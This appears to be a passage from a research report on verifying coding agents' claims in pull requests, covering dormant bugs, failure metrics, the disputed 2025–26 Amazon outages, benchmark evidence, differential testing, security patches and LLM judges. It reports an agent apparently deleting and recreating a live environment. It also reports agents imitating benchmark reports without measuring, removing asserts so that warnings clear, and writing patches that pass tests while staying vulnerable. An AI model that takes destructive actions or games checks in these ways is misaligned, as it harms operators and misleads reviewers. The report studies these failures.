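1. The faulty code runs on the relevant input. Someone has to export an event that falls in that hour, and few people plan anything for half past one on a Sunday morning.
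2. Someone notices. A crash is hard to miss, but a nurse whose night shift appears an hour late may assume that she typed it wrong.
3. Someone reports it. The nurse may just correct the entry by hand.
4. A developer traces the fault to the agent's change. A maintainer who rewrites the whole function may never ask where the fault came from.

Delays and losses add up across the four steps. If each step has an 84% chance of happening within six months, given the ones before it, only about half of all false claims come to light in that time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50).

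The first step depends more on how often the code runs than on how many days have passed. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports that at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, an error with a one-in-a-million chance occurred a few times a second in 2015 and now occurs thousands of times a second. If the calendar handles 1,000 exports a day, an equally rare error has a 3% chance of occurring in a month.

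As a rough standard, if code has run n times without a failure, and somebody would have noticed any failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/n. At a rate of exactly 3/n, the chance of n clean runs is only about 5%. A month of 30,000 clean exports therefore makes a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 unlikely. This assumes that future exports resemble past ones, so the 30,000 exports are no evidence about Chile if nobody there uses the calendar yet.

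Some code rarely runs, even in busy systems. AWS has been searching for subtle bugs with AI models and automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse what a program can do. The search found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, and Brooker reports that subtle bugs tend to cluster in the code that handles errors and failures. His article promotes an AWS product, but the pattern is plausible. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests also rarely reach the error handling in agents' changes, so ordinary use may take longest to check the code that tests skip most often.

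*Impact of Installation Counts on Perceived Quality* (2011) studied Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and found that the number of defects people report in a package depends on how many people install it, regardless of the package's age or type. A little-used project can therefore have fewer reported defects than a popular one simply because fewer people are there to report them.

### The chance that a quiet claim is false

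Let p be the chance that a claim is false at the time of the merge, and S the share of false claims that are still undetected after some period. If true claims never cause false alarms, the chance that a claim is false after a quiet period is:

chance = pS / (pS + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all changes whose claims are false but undetected. The denominator is that share plus the share of changes whose claims are true.

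In a hypothetical project that merges 1,000 changes, 100 (10%) make false claims. Half of the remaining false claims are discovered every six months. After a year, 925 changes have run without trouble: the 900 with true claims and 25 with false claims that nobody has discovered. The chance that one of these changes makes a false claim is therefore 25 in 925, or 2.7%.

The last column of the table changes one assumption. In that column, 40% of the false claims are about code that never runs, like the calendar function that the export doesn't call. Only the other 60% are discovered, at the same rate as before.

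| Time without trouble | Chance of a false claim, if all the code runs | Chance of a false claim, if 40% of false claims are in code that never runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 7 days | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| 1 month | 9.0% | 9.4% |
| 6 months | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 12 months | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 24 months | 0.7% | 4.6% |

A month without trouble barely changes the odds in either column. In the last column, waiting longer eventually stops helping, because the chance can never fall below 4.3%. To learn more, someone would have to run the unused code deliberately.

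The formula also gives the time to wait. If all the code runs, the chance of a false claim falls to 1% after about 21 months without trouble, or about 32 months if 30% of the claims were false to begin with. A project that knows little about an agent's record therefore needs a longer quiet period before trusting the agent's changes.

False alarms make little difference here. If 10% of the true claims also attracted a revert or a complaint during the year, fewer true claims would remain in the quiet group, and the 2.7% would rise only to 3.0%. The result depends mainly on S, which is hard to estimate because it includes faults that nobody has found.

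The example also assumes that users discover false claims at a steady rate. In practice, they probably find the obvious faults within days and the obscure ones over years. A team that sees many problems in the first week and few in the second might wrongly conclude that it has found nearly all of them.

### How long real faults stay hidden

Research on older, mostly human-written software gives some idea of the delays. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* covers 20 open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation. In these projects, 33% of bugs were dormant, meaning that people reported them only in a later version than the one that introduced them. Of the bugs that people reported in a version, 18.9% had come from an earlier one. A bug count for a new version therefore misses many of the bugs introduced in that version and includes some from earlier versions.

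Dormant bugs also corrupt the data researchers use to predict where defects will occur. Falessi et al. (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, explain that researchers may label code defect-free when it contains a defect nobody has found yet. Anyone who labels a pull request "claim true" because no problem has been reported since the merge risks the same error.

Security vulnerabilities often stay hidden much longer. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues estimated how long vulnerabilities stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects before being fixed. The average was four years, according to *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22* (2022), a summary from their university, TU Darmstadt. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL,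 which encrypts internet connections.

In *Security bug lifetime* (2016), Kees Cook cites a 2010 analysis by Jon Corbet in which Linux kernel security bugs went unnoticed for roughly five years on average. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years in OpenBSD, another operating system, and found that 62% were already in the code when that period began.

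The true delays are probably even longer than these, because researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after someone finds it. Vulnerabilities that are still hidden would raise the average.

Studies of agents' code use much shorter windows. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for verified fixes within 30 days, and He and colleagues counted bug fixes within 7 and 14 days at the company where the revert share stayed flat. If vulnerabilities were found at a steady rate and lasted four years on average, a 30-day window would catch about 2% of them. At that rate, a month without trouble would lower a 10% chance of a false claim to 9.8%, and a year without trouble would lower it only to 8.0%.

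Most faults aren't vulnerabilities, though. A vulnerability can leave ordinary use unaffected until someone looks for it, but users notice a broken export at once. In the Android projects that Shimagaki and colleagues studied, maintainers who reverted a change because it introduced a bug did so after a median of one day. A 30-day window is reasonable for faults that show up this quickly, as long as nobody treats the result as a count of all faults.

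Short windows can also distort comparisons between agents and people. Suppose 10% of each group's changes make false claims, but it takes six months to find half of the people's false claims and a year to find half of the agent's, because the agent's mistakes look more plausible. After 30 days, about 1.1% of the people's changes would have a known fault, compared with 0.6% of the agent's. The agent would seem about twice as reliable, although its claims were false equally often. If the agent's mistakes were more obvious than people's, the comparison would favour people instead.

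Watching agents' code for longer can't solve this yet, because most of it is less than two years old and faults that take four years to surface have not had time to appear. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* found that vulnerable code had a shorter life than other code, so old code seems somewhat less suspect than its trouble-free record alone would suggest. But the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed also rose from year to year, partly because the code itself was getting older.

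### Change failure rate

Companies that run their own software can watch production directly. Many use measures from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google Cloud project that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's change failure rate is the share of deployments (releases of new code into production) that fail (RedMonk, 2025). In 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production problem.

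Both rates count deployments, and one deployment can contain many changes. If 1% of changes cause a failure, a team's change failure rate is 1% when it deploys them one at a time and about 9.6% when it deploys the same changes in batches of ten. A team might start using larger batches when agents produce more changes than it can release separately. A failed deployment, like a revert, can also follow a change whose description was true.

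DORA's 2025 report surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals, according to Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute*. It found that teams that used AI more tended to deliver software faster but less stably. Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* describes the instability as more change failures and more rework. cusy's *DORA Report 2025* notes that the link between AI use and faster delivery was new that year, while the link with instability had continued.

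These results are hard to convert into a failure rate for AI-written code. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the report expresses its effects in standard deviations from the mean, which are relative measures and don't show how many extra failures to expect in 100 deployments. Playtech points out that DORA's researchers also didn't demonstrate that AI-written code directly causes more failures, since teams were making more changes at the same time.

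Many organisations that adopt AI go through an early period of instability and lower productivity, according to a 2026 DORA report summarised in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026). Developers need time to learn the tools, they have more code to check, and testing and approval become bottlenecks. A failure rate from the first few months may therefore reflect the transition as much as the quality of the code.

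Faros, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reports much larger numbers. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives a 242.7% increase in incidents per pull request for 2026, based on Faros's own data rather than DORA's survey. Pull requests in the same data also grew 51.3% in size, so part of the increase may reflect more code in each one.

A revert rate and a change failure rate can count largely the same events, so low values for both are not necessarily two separate pieces of evidence. Swarmia, another measurement tool, looks for reverts of earlier pull requests and records each one it finds as a change failure, according to its *Automatic change failure detection*. If maintainers revert fewer changes, both rates fall.

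Swarmia's other rules can blame the wrong deployment:

- A team can set a filter so that any pull request with a word such as "hotfix" in its title counts as a repair. Swarmia then marks the preceding deployment as the failure. If a developer repairs a two-year-old bug on Friday, Thursday's deployment gets the blame.
- When a team returns to an earlier version, Swarmia marks the first deployment after that version. If a team deploys versions 1, 2 and 3 and then goes back to 1, version 2 gets the blame even if the fault arrived with version 3.

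These shortcuts work tolerably when teams find faults quickly and deploy one change at a time. They work worst for dormant bugs, because many unrelated deployments come between the fault and its repair. To judge a pull request from such data, a researcher would have to find the cause of the incident.

### The disputed Amazon outages

Finding the cause of an outage can be difficult even when the outage makes the news. In February and March 2026, the Financial Times linked several failures at Amazon to AI tools, and Amazon disputed most of the reporting.

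The best-known AWS failure of that period, a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that took ChatGPT and many other companies' services offline, isn't part of the dispute. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes it to a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish) in the automation that manages internet addresses for an AWS database service. The published cause didn't involve AI-written code.

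In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. In *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, Jacobs cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. A copy of the Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required.

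Amazon blamed "user error", not AI. It said that somebody had misconfigured a role, which is a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, the company made peer review mandatory for access to production. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

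The two accounts are compatible. If Kiro did delete the environment, the outage required both its decision to do so and the permission to carry it out. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show whether a person would have chosen to delete a live system in order to change it.

Neither explanation shows whether Kiro made a false claim. Kiro could have accurately described its bad plan to the engineer ("I will delete this environment and build it again") or falsely called it a minor correction, and the outage would have looked the same. The outage is good evidence that the permissions and review were too weak, but we can't use it to label Kiro's description true or false without a record of what Kiro wrote.

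The Financial Times also reported an earlier incident involving Q Developer, another Amazon tool. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the failure was in a system outside AWS or one that customers don't use. Too little information is public to count the incident as evidence either way.

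In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon first attributed that outage to a software code deployment (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

An internal Amazon document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Outsiders can't tell whether the removal corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassing fact. Roytburg also cites a CNBC report that a senior vice president had told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established.

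Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still described the cause as "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. It also denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

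Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about the company, mocked the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. It is a real distinction, though, and it affects what the incident can test:

| | Cost Explorer | Shopping site |
|---|---|---|
| Reported role of AI | An agent deleted and recreated a live environment | AI-assisted changes contributed to several incidents |
| Amazon's explanation | An engineer had overly broad permissions | In one incident, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool |
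| What the failure tests most directly | Permissions and review | In that one incident, the tool's advice and the limits on an engineer's mistake |
| What would test a claim about a change | A record of what the agent said it would do | The description of any AI-assisted change that caused an outage |

By Amazon's account, the shopping-site incident comes closer to exposing a false statement by an AI, since the tool's advice was wrong. But a study that searched for faulty AI-written code would miss this incident, so it could report a different number of AI failures at Amazon than a study that searched for outages involving AI, even if both agreed on the facts.

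The Cost Explorer outage also shows how little customer silence can mean. According to Amazon, not one customer contacted the company about it.

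## Which outcomes can check claims of speed, security or unchanged behaviour?

Some false claims cause no trouble however long anyone waits. If an agent says it has halved export time and it hasn't, the exports still arrive and nobody has a reason to revert the change. A security hole harms nobody until someone attacks it, and a small change in behaviour may break only a program in another repository. To test these claims, someone usually has to run a check on purpose:

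| Claim | What would make it false | Later event that might reveal it | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Halves export time" | Exports take more than half as long as before | Response times in production don't fall | Time both versions repeatedly on the same work |
| "Reorganises the export code" | Any input gives a different result | A complaint from someone who relied on the old result | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results |
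| "Blocks access to other people's calendars" | Any request still gets through | An attack, or a second fix for the same flaw | Repeat the original attack, and variants of it, on the new code |

### A speed-up smaller than the noise

Suppose the calendar agent claims to have cut export time by 5%. A maintainer exports the same calendar five times with each version on the same machine:

| Version | Time for each run (ms) | Average (ms) |
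|---|---|---|
| Old | 204, 191, 212, 198, 195 | 200 |
| New | 187, 206, 183, 199, 175 | 190 |

The averages differ by exactly 5%, or 10 ms, but the times for a single version vary by 21 ms or more. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 ms slower to 26 ms faster, so these runs are consistent with no gain. Someone who ran each version only once could have reported anything from a 17% gain to an 8% loss. With 100 runs of each version and the same spread, the interval would extend about 3 ms either side of the average difference, which is narrow enough to confirm a 10 ms gain.

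The maintainer should also alternate between the versions. If she runs the old one five times and then the new one five times, a backup that starts halfway through will slow only the new one.

### Staged release

A precise benchmark can still mislead if it doesn't resemble real use. A staged release avoids this by sending part of the live traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Both versions then handle the same kind of load at the same time, so the team can compare their response times and error rates before releasing the new version to everyone. The system should assign requests or users at random, because if the first users are staff with small calendars, the new version will look faster than it is.

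The share of traffic sent to the new version affects how long the comparison takes. Suppose the calendar handles 1,000 exports a day, and export times have a standard deviation of 100 ms because some calendars are huge. If the new version gets 5% of the traffic, measuring the difference to within 5 ms takes about a month. An even split takes about six days, but exposes ten times as many users to any fault in the new code. The maintainers of a library that other people install have no traffic to divide, so they have to rely on benchmarks or user reports.

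### Do agents measure their speed-ups?

*How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) noted that there was little evidence on whether agents' performance changes produce measurable improvements. Qi and colleagues have since run the code and found that many merged changes fell short of the promised speed-up.

A much larger study looks at what evidence the pull requests themselves contain. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent pull requests with 1,130 human ones from the same weeks, up to June 2026. Three language models classified the evidence, and a separate program searched the text for measurements:

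| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some evidence for the performance claim | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, relied mainly on a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Of those, relied mainly on reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Of those, reported at least one measurement | 50.9% | 52.4% |

Only about 42% of the pull requests in each group gave any measurement. The search for measurements can't read numbers in screenshots, so it will have missed some, but about one in eight of the pull requests it flagged contained no real measurement.

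Agents' use of benchmarks as evidence has risen quickly. In the second quarter of 2025, benchmarks were the main evidence in 31.6% of the agent pull requests that included any evidence, compared with 49.4% of the human ones. A year later, the shares were 60.1% for agents and 58.7% for humans.

The apparent gap between agents and people also depends on the sample. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the pilot for this study, found evidence in 45.7% of agents' performance pull requests and 63.6% of people's. The larger study found it in 69.5% and 74.1% during the first half of its period, which covers roughly the same months. Much of the difference between the two studies therefore probably comes from changes in the sample and the labelling. The pilot had only 83 human pull requests, and they came from more popular repositories than the agents' pull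 requests did.

A reported measurement is still only a claim. Peng and colleagues didn't run any code, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate the form of a benchmark report without measuring better. The reports also tend to leave out drawbacks. Caching makes a program faster by keeping results in memory, so it often uses more memory. Of 96 caching or buffering changes reported to improve speed or data access, only 17 were also reported to increase memory use. A claim that a change halves export time could be true even if the change makes the server run out of memory.

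### Running the old and new versions side by side

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Wang and colleagues' PatchDiff did this with AI patches and human fixes. For a claim of unchanged behaviour, the old version's results are the expected ones.

For a reorganised export function, the check could work like this:

1. Save 10,000 real export requests, along with the calendars they used.
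2. Run them all through the old version twice. Ignore anything that differs between those two runs, such as the time at which the program created each file.
3. Run them through the new version and list every other difference, including errors.

If all 10,000 results match, it is unlikely that more than about 3 in 10,000 similar requests behave differently. The comparison doesn't cover unusual requests that nobody made, so the maintainer should add some, such as one for an event on 29 February. She should also compare side effects, because two versions could produce identical files while one sends every guest a second invitation.

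A difference in results doesn't always refute the description. If a pull request reorganises the code and also fixes the clock-change bug, some results ought to change, and the maintainer has to check that only the affected events differ.

### Merged refactorings with new warnings

Studies of real refactorings have mostly measured what is easier to collect. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) examined 438 agent pull requests from AIDev that were labelled as refactoring, 321 of them written by Codex. The researchers ran the static-analysis tools Pylint, which checks for errors and poor style, and Bandit, which checks for security risks, on the files before and after each commit.

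Maintainers merged 322 of the pull requests (73.5%). Pylint produced usable results for 239 of these. At least one new issue appeared in 129 of the 239 (54%), although 73 of those 129 also removed old issues. Bandit found new issues in 27 merged pull requests.

Neither the merge rate nor the warnings show whether the programs still behaved the same. A maintainer can merge a refactoring without running it. The most common new warning, "line too long", appeared 6,824 times and has no bearing on what a program does. The 157 new undefined variables that Pylint reported are a better reason to doubt that behaviour was unchanged. As with the SonarQube warnings, a change in behaviour might also produce no warning, for example if an agent accidentally changed the calendar's default reminder from 30 minutes to 15.

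A change can remove warnings by altering behaviour. Almukhtar and colleagues read 100 cases where the number of warnings fell most sharply. The most common operation was deleting code, which they recorded 42 times. In 16 cases the agent removed an "assert", an instruction that stops the program if a condition is false, and it substituted an explicit check in only 4. If the assert rejected events that end before they begin, removing it would clear Bandit's warning and let those events through.

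### Breaks in other people's projects

A refactoring can pass all of a project's own tests and still break code in other repositories that relied on the old behaviour. *I depended on you and you broke me* (Venturini, Cogo and colleagues, 2021) measured how often library updates caused this kind of damage before coding agents were in use. The researchers took a random sample of 384 packages from npm, the main collection of JavaScript libraries. For each release of a package, they installed the versions of other libraries that it would have used at the time, and ran the package's tests whenever one of those libraries had changed.

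Updates to other libraries had broken 11.7% of the packages at least once. For most npm libraries, the version number is a claim about compatibility. A patch release (such as 2.4.1 to 2.4.2) should only fix bugs and a minor release (2.4 to 2.5) should only add features, while a major release (2 to 3) may break existing uses. About 44% of the breaks came from patch releases and another 44% from minor ones, neither of which should break existing uses.

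Many of the updates deliberately changed a feature, so this figure doesn't show how often claims of unchanged behaviour are false. The study also counts only breaks that the affected package's own tests caught.

One of the breaks took almost three years to appear. In November 2015, a function in the library ember-cli-qunit began returning a different type of object, and nothing failed. In August 2018, another library, broccoli-plugin, began rejecting that type, and packages that used both could no longer install properly. The 2015 change had introduced the problem, but anyone watching only ember-cli-qunit's repository would have seen that change work for years.

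Even when a dependent project's tests fail, the error messages may not identify the library as the cause. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program that organises visits to coffee shops. It used a function from a library called lodash to pick three venues at random. After a lodash upgrade, the function ignored the number requested and returned one venue. Six of the program's tests failed, but the error messages pointed only to the test file and didn't mention lodash. The upgrade was to a major release, so the change didn't contradict any promise of compatibility.

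To find such causes, Chen and colleagues run the failing test with the old and new versions of the library and record each call to it. They then look for calls that return different results, giving priority to those that the project's own code makes. Searching by hand would be slow, because across their 100 test cases the two library versions differed by a median of 115,866 lines.

A maintainer could run the same comparison before a release by running the tests of some projects that depend on the library with both versions. A test that passes with the old version and fails with the new one is good evidence that behaviour has changed, but a test that fails with both is not.

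### A security fix that lasted nine years

A fix can stop the reported attack and still leave the vulnerability open to a slightly different one. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An attacker could put "../" in a file's name to make the library write the file outside the intended folder, perhaps over something important.

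In 2016, the maintainers added a check that the file's full path began with the folder's path. If the folder is /tmp/x/target, that check also accepts /tmp/x/target_EVIL, because the text starts with the same characters:

| Name in the archive | Where the file would go | Original code | 2016 fix | 2025 fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notes.txt | /tmp/x/target/notes.txt | Writes it | Writes it | Writes it |
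| ../escape.txt | /tmp/x/escape.txt | Writes it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| ../target_EVIL/f | /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f | Writes it | Writes it | Rejects it |

The 2016 fix passes a test that repeats the reported attack, shown in the second row. The vulnerability in the third row remained for more than nine years, until the maintainers required a slash after the folder's name.

The evidence that a security fix failed is often a second fix. For example, *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites a vulnerability in PyYAML, a Python library for reading data files, that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities attributes to an incomplete fix for an earlier one. But vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years, so a second fix may take a long time to appear. A lack of known attacks is also weak evidence that a fix worked, because perhaps nobody has looked for one, and a successful attacker has good reason to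 keep quiet.

### Vulnerability patches that pass the tests

Functional tests check that a program does what legitimate users need, so they often pass whether or not an attack still works. Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, had a language model write 319 patches for 64 known Java vulnerabilities, then ran each project's functional tests and an attack on the patched code. Of the 112 patches that passed all the functional tests, 33 (29%) were still vulnerable to the attack. The model was a small one from Google's Gemini Flash series (the paper gives its version as both 2.0 and 3.0), and it couldn't run the code or revise its patches.

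Newer agents do better against the attack that the grader uses. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave agents descriptions of 112 real bugs from 84 projects:

| Model | Passed the project's existing tests | Stopped the known attack | Passed the developers' new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 97.3% | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6% | 84.8% | 48.2% |
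| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.6% | 90.2% | 60.7% |

The first two columns imply that at least 20% of Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the existing tests while the attack still worked. For Opus 4.7, the minimum is about 4%.

The last column uses a test that the developers wrote for their own fix. Even with Opus 4.7, 32.7% of the patches that stopped the attack failed this test. A patch can close the vulnerability and still fail because it breaks a legitimate use. In one case, PHP's "range" function crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting every mixture of types, but PHP is supposed to accept a number with text that contains a number. For such a patch, "Fixes the crash" would be true, but "Other uses are unaffected" would be false.

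Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured the two problems separately. They tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs:

| What the patch had to do | Pass rate of the top three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original attack | Over 97% |
| Stop several related attacks | 75% to 82% |
| Stop them and keep normal behaviour correct | About half |

The first drop reflects patches that stopped one attack but left the flaw open to others. One example comes from an earlier benchmark that Shen and colleagues also studied. In mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, the compiler sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The agent added a check where the crash occurred, so the reported attack failed, but the compiler still packed the arguments wrongly, and a similar operation on lists could trigger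 the same fault.

The percentages would probably be higher for ordinary vulnerabilities. Shen and colleagues chose ones whose cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report, because agents tend to edit those functions even when the cause is elsewhere.

### Attacking the patched code

To check a security fix directly, a tester runs the original attack on the old code, where it must succeed, and then on the new code, where it must fail. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run, in which the tester removes the patch and the attack must succeed again. This helps rule out that something else, such as a changed setting, stopped the attack.

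Iranmanesh and colleagues record each attack on a patched program as successful, blocked or inconclusive. If the program doesn't build or the attack times out, the result is inconclusive and doesn't count as evidence that the patch works.

The tester then has to look for variants. In *P2Patch*, one AI agent repairs the program and another tries to break the repaired version. The next repair must block each successful attack, for up to four rounds. For 41 of the 101 known vulnerabilities tested, the attacking agent found another attack that worked after the first repair had blocked the original one. Some of the new attacks may have been close copies of the old ones, since the system automatically rejected only exact repeats.

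People's fixes had gaps too. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, the researchers found an attack that still worked after the project's official fix. The project's developers later closed 14 of these gaps.

Attacking the repairs made them stronger, but some attacks still succeeded. On a set of attacks that the agents never saw, a single repair attempt blocked 78.1% on average and the full process blocked 84.7%. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have found more holes as the attacker or left fewer as the repairer. In four of the runs, the attacker was still finding new ways in during the last round, so the search ended only because it reached its limit.

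## How can outcomes be turned into labels one can trust?

Every outcome covered so far misses false claims, flags true ones, or does both. Several of them used in the right order give better labels than any one alone. The procedure below starts from a description such as "Fixes exported events shifting by an hour when clocks change":

| Step | Main cost | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Restate the claim as something a test or a person could refute | Some expert time for each claim | Disagreement about what the claim means |
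| 2. Write a test from that statement without seeing the patch | Model calls or a developer's time, with many failed attempts | Tests that repeat the patch's mistakes |
| 3. Run the test on the old code and on the new code | Two working builds of the project | Tests that pass whether or not the fault is gone |
| 4. Collect reverts, fixes and complaints | Months of waiting, and work to trace each one to its cause | Faults in cases that the test's author didn't think of |
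| 5. Have people audit a random sample, including changes with no bad outcome | The most expert time of any step | False claims that all the earlier steps miss |

### Agreeing on what the claim means

The first step matters because experts who judge the same patch often apply different standards. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google in which three of the researchers judged 52 patches for five bugs. Each wrote their own list of what a valid fix had to do, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.31. When two of them used the same list, kappa rose to between 0.53 and 0.84. When one person judged the patches twice with two different lists, kappa between the two sets of judgments was only 0.35 to 0.49.

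A language model can draft the list, but people have to edit it. Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from bug reports and human fixes, usually by deleting requirements that a correct fix didn't need. In ten drafts, they loosened requirements that favoured the human fix over other valid ones. An ordinary pull request has no second fix to compare with, so the list would have to come from its description and the linked issue.

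The list should contain only what would make the claim false. Many of the patches that failed Google's lists broke rules about style or design, which don't affect whether the bug is gone.

### Tests written from the claim

*Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025) describes how to test a bug fix this way. A model receives the issue and the old code and writes a test, which should fail on the old code and pass once a developer applies the fix. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains that the model doesn't see the fix because in real use there may not be one yet. Hiding the fix also helps with labelling, because the model can't copy mistakes from the fix into the test.

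*Issue2Test* (2025) produced a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for only 84 of 276 issues (30.4%), compared with 21.7% for the best earlier tool. Labels from such tests therefore cover a minority of claims, and probably the easier ones.

A test can also go from failing to passing for a reason unrelated to the issue. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) describes one such test from Pynguin, a tool that generates tests without being given the issue. The test failed before a Django fix and passed afterwards but didn't reproduce the reported fault. The researchers also sampled 50 tests written by a model that was given the issue, and all 50 targeted it.

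These studies checked their tests against fixes already known to work. An agent's new patch has no such guarantee, so some results need a person to interpret them:

| Old code | New code | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The claim holds in the tested case |
| Fails | Fails | The claim is false, or the test asks for something else |
| Passes | Passes | The test never reproduced the fault, so it isn't evidence for the fix |
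| Passes | Fails | The change broke something, or altered it on purpose |

A claim such as "Other exports are unaffected" usually runs into the problem in the last row. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) uses the pull request's description to resolve it. The paper's tool, Testora, has a model write small programs that use the edited functions, runs them on the code before and after the change, and checks whether the pull request explains any difference. One pull request in the scientific library SciPy said only that a function would accept more kinds of array. Testora found that the function's result for the same numbers had changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285.

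Testora gives its model the patch, which does less harm here because the programs contain no expected answers. The tool took 12.3 minutes and $0.003 in model fees per pull request. In judging which differences were unintended, it had a precision of 58% and a recall of 60%, so about four in ten of its warnings were wrong and it missed four in ten of the real cases.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to infer a change's purpose from its title, summary and code, then list mistakes a developer might make in pursuing that purpose. The model adds each mistake to the old code and writes a test that catches it. If that test passes on the unmodified old code but fails on the real change, the change may contain a similar mistake.

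This happened for 7.9% of the changes tested. Automated filters cut the number that people had to review by about 70%, and the team then asked engineers about 41 failures. The engineers confirmed 8 as bugs, 4 of which would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33 took only minutes each to dismiss. A researcher who had labelled all 41 changes as faulty would have been wrong about 80% of them.

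### How accurate are LLM judges?

Having a language model read each patch and decide whether it works is much cheaper, and one study of follow-up fixes did this for pairs of pull requests. Shi and colleagues compared such a judge with the consensus of three people on 115 patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested three judges on patches by 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, using the benchmark's tests as the reference.

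| Judge | What it saw | Wrong patches it rejected | Correct patches it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Shi and colleagues) | Bug report, patch and edited list of requirements | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol (Li) | Issue and patch | 60% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Li) | Issue and patch | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini (Li) | Issue and patch | 34% | 87% |

The last three rows are medians across agents. Two of those judges accepted about two-thirds of the patches that failed the tests. In some of these cases the tests may have been wrong, because another model, which was also given the maintainers' fix, disagreed with the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted.

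The human-edited list seems to help. The Google judge's kappa with the human consensus was 0.57 with the edited list, 0.38 with the unedited list, and 0.39 with the human fix instead of a list.

A judge's rejections look more reliable than its acceptances when many of the patches are invalid. In Google's sample, 62% of the patches were invalid, and 94% of the judge's rejections were right. If only 10% had been invalid and the judge's error rates had stayed the same, only about half of its rejections would have been right.

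A judge of claims also has to read what the agent wrote, which might persuade it. Li tested this by adding the agent's final message to some of the prompts. The rate at which judges accepted failed patches changed by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Overconfident messages therefore don't seem to have swayed these judges much on average.

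### Why the audit must include changes with no bad outcome

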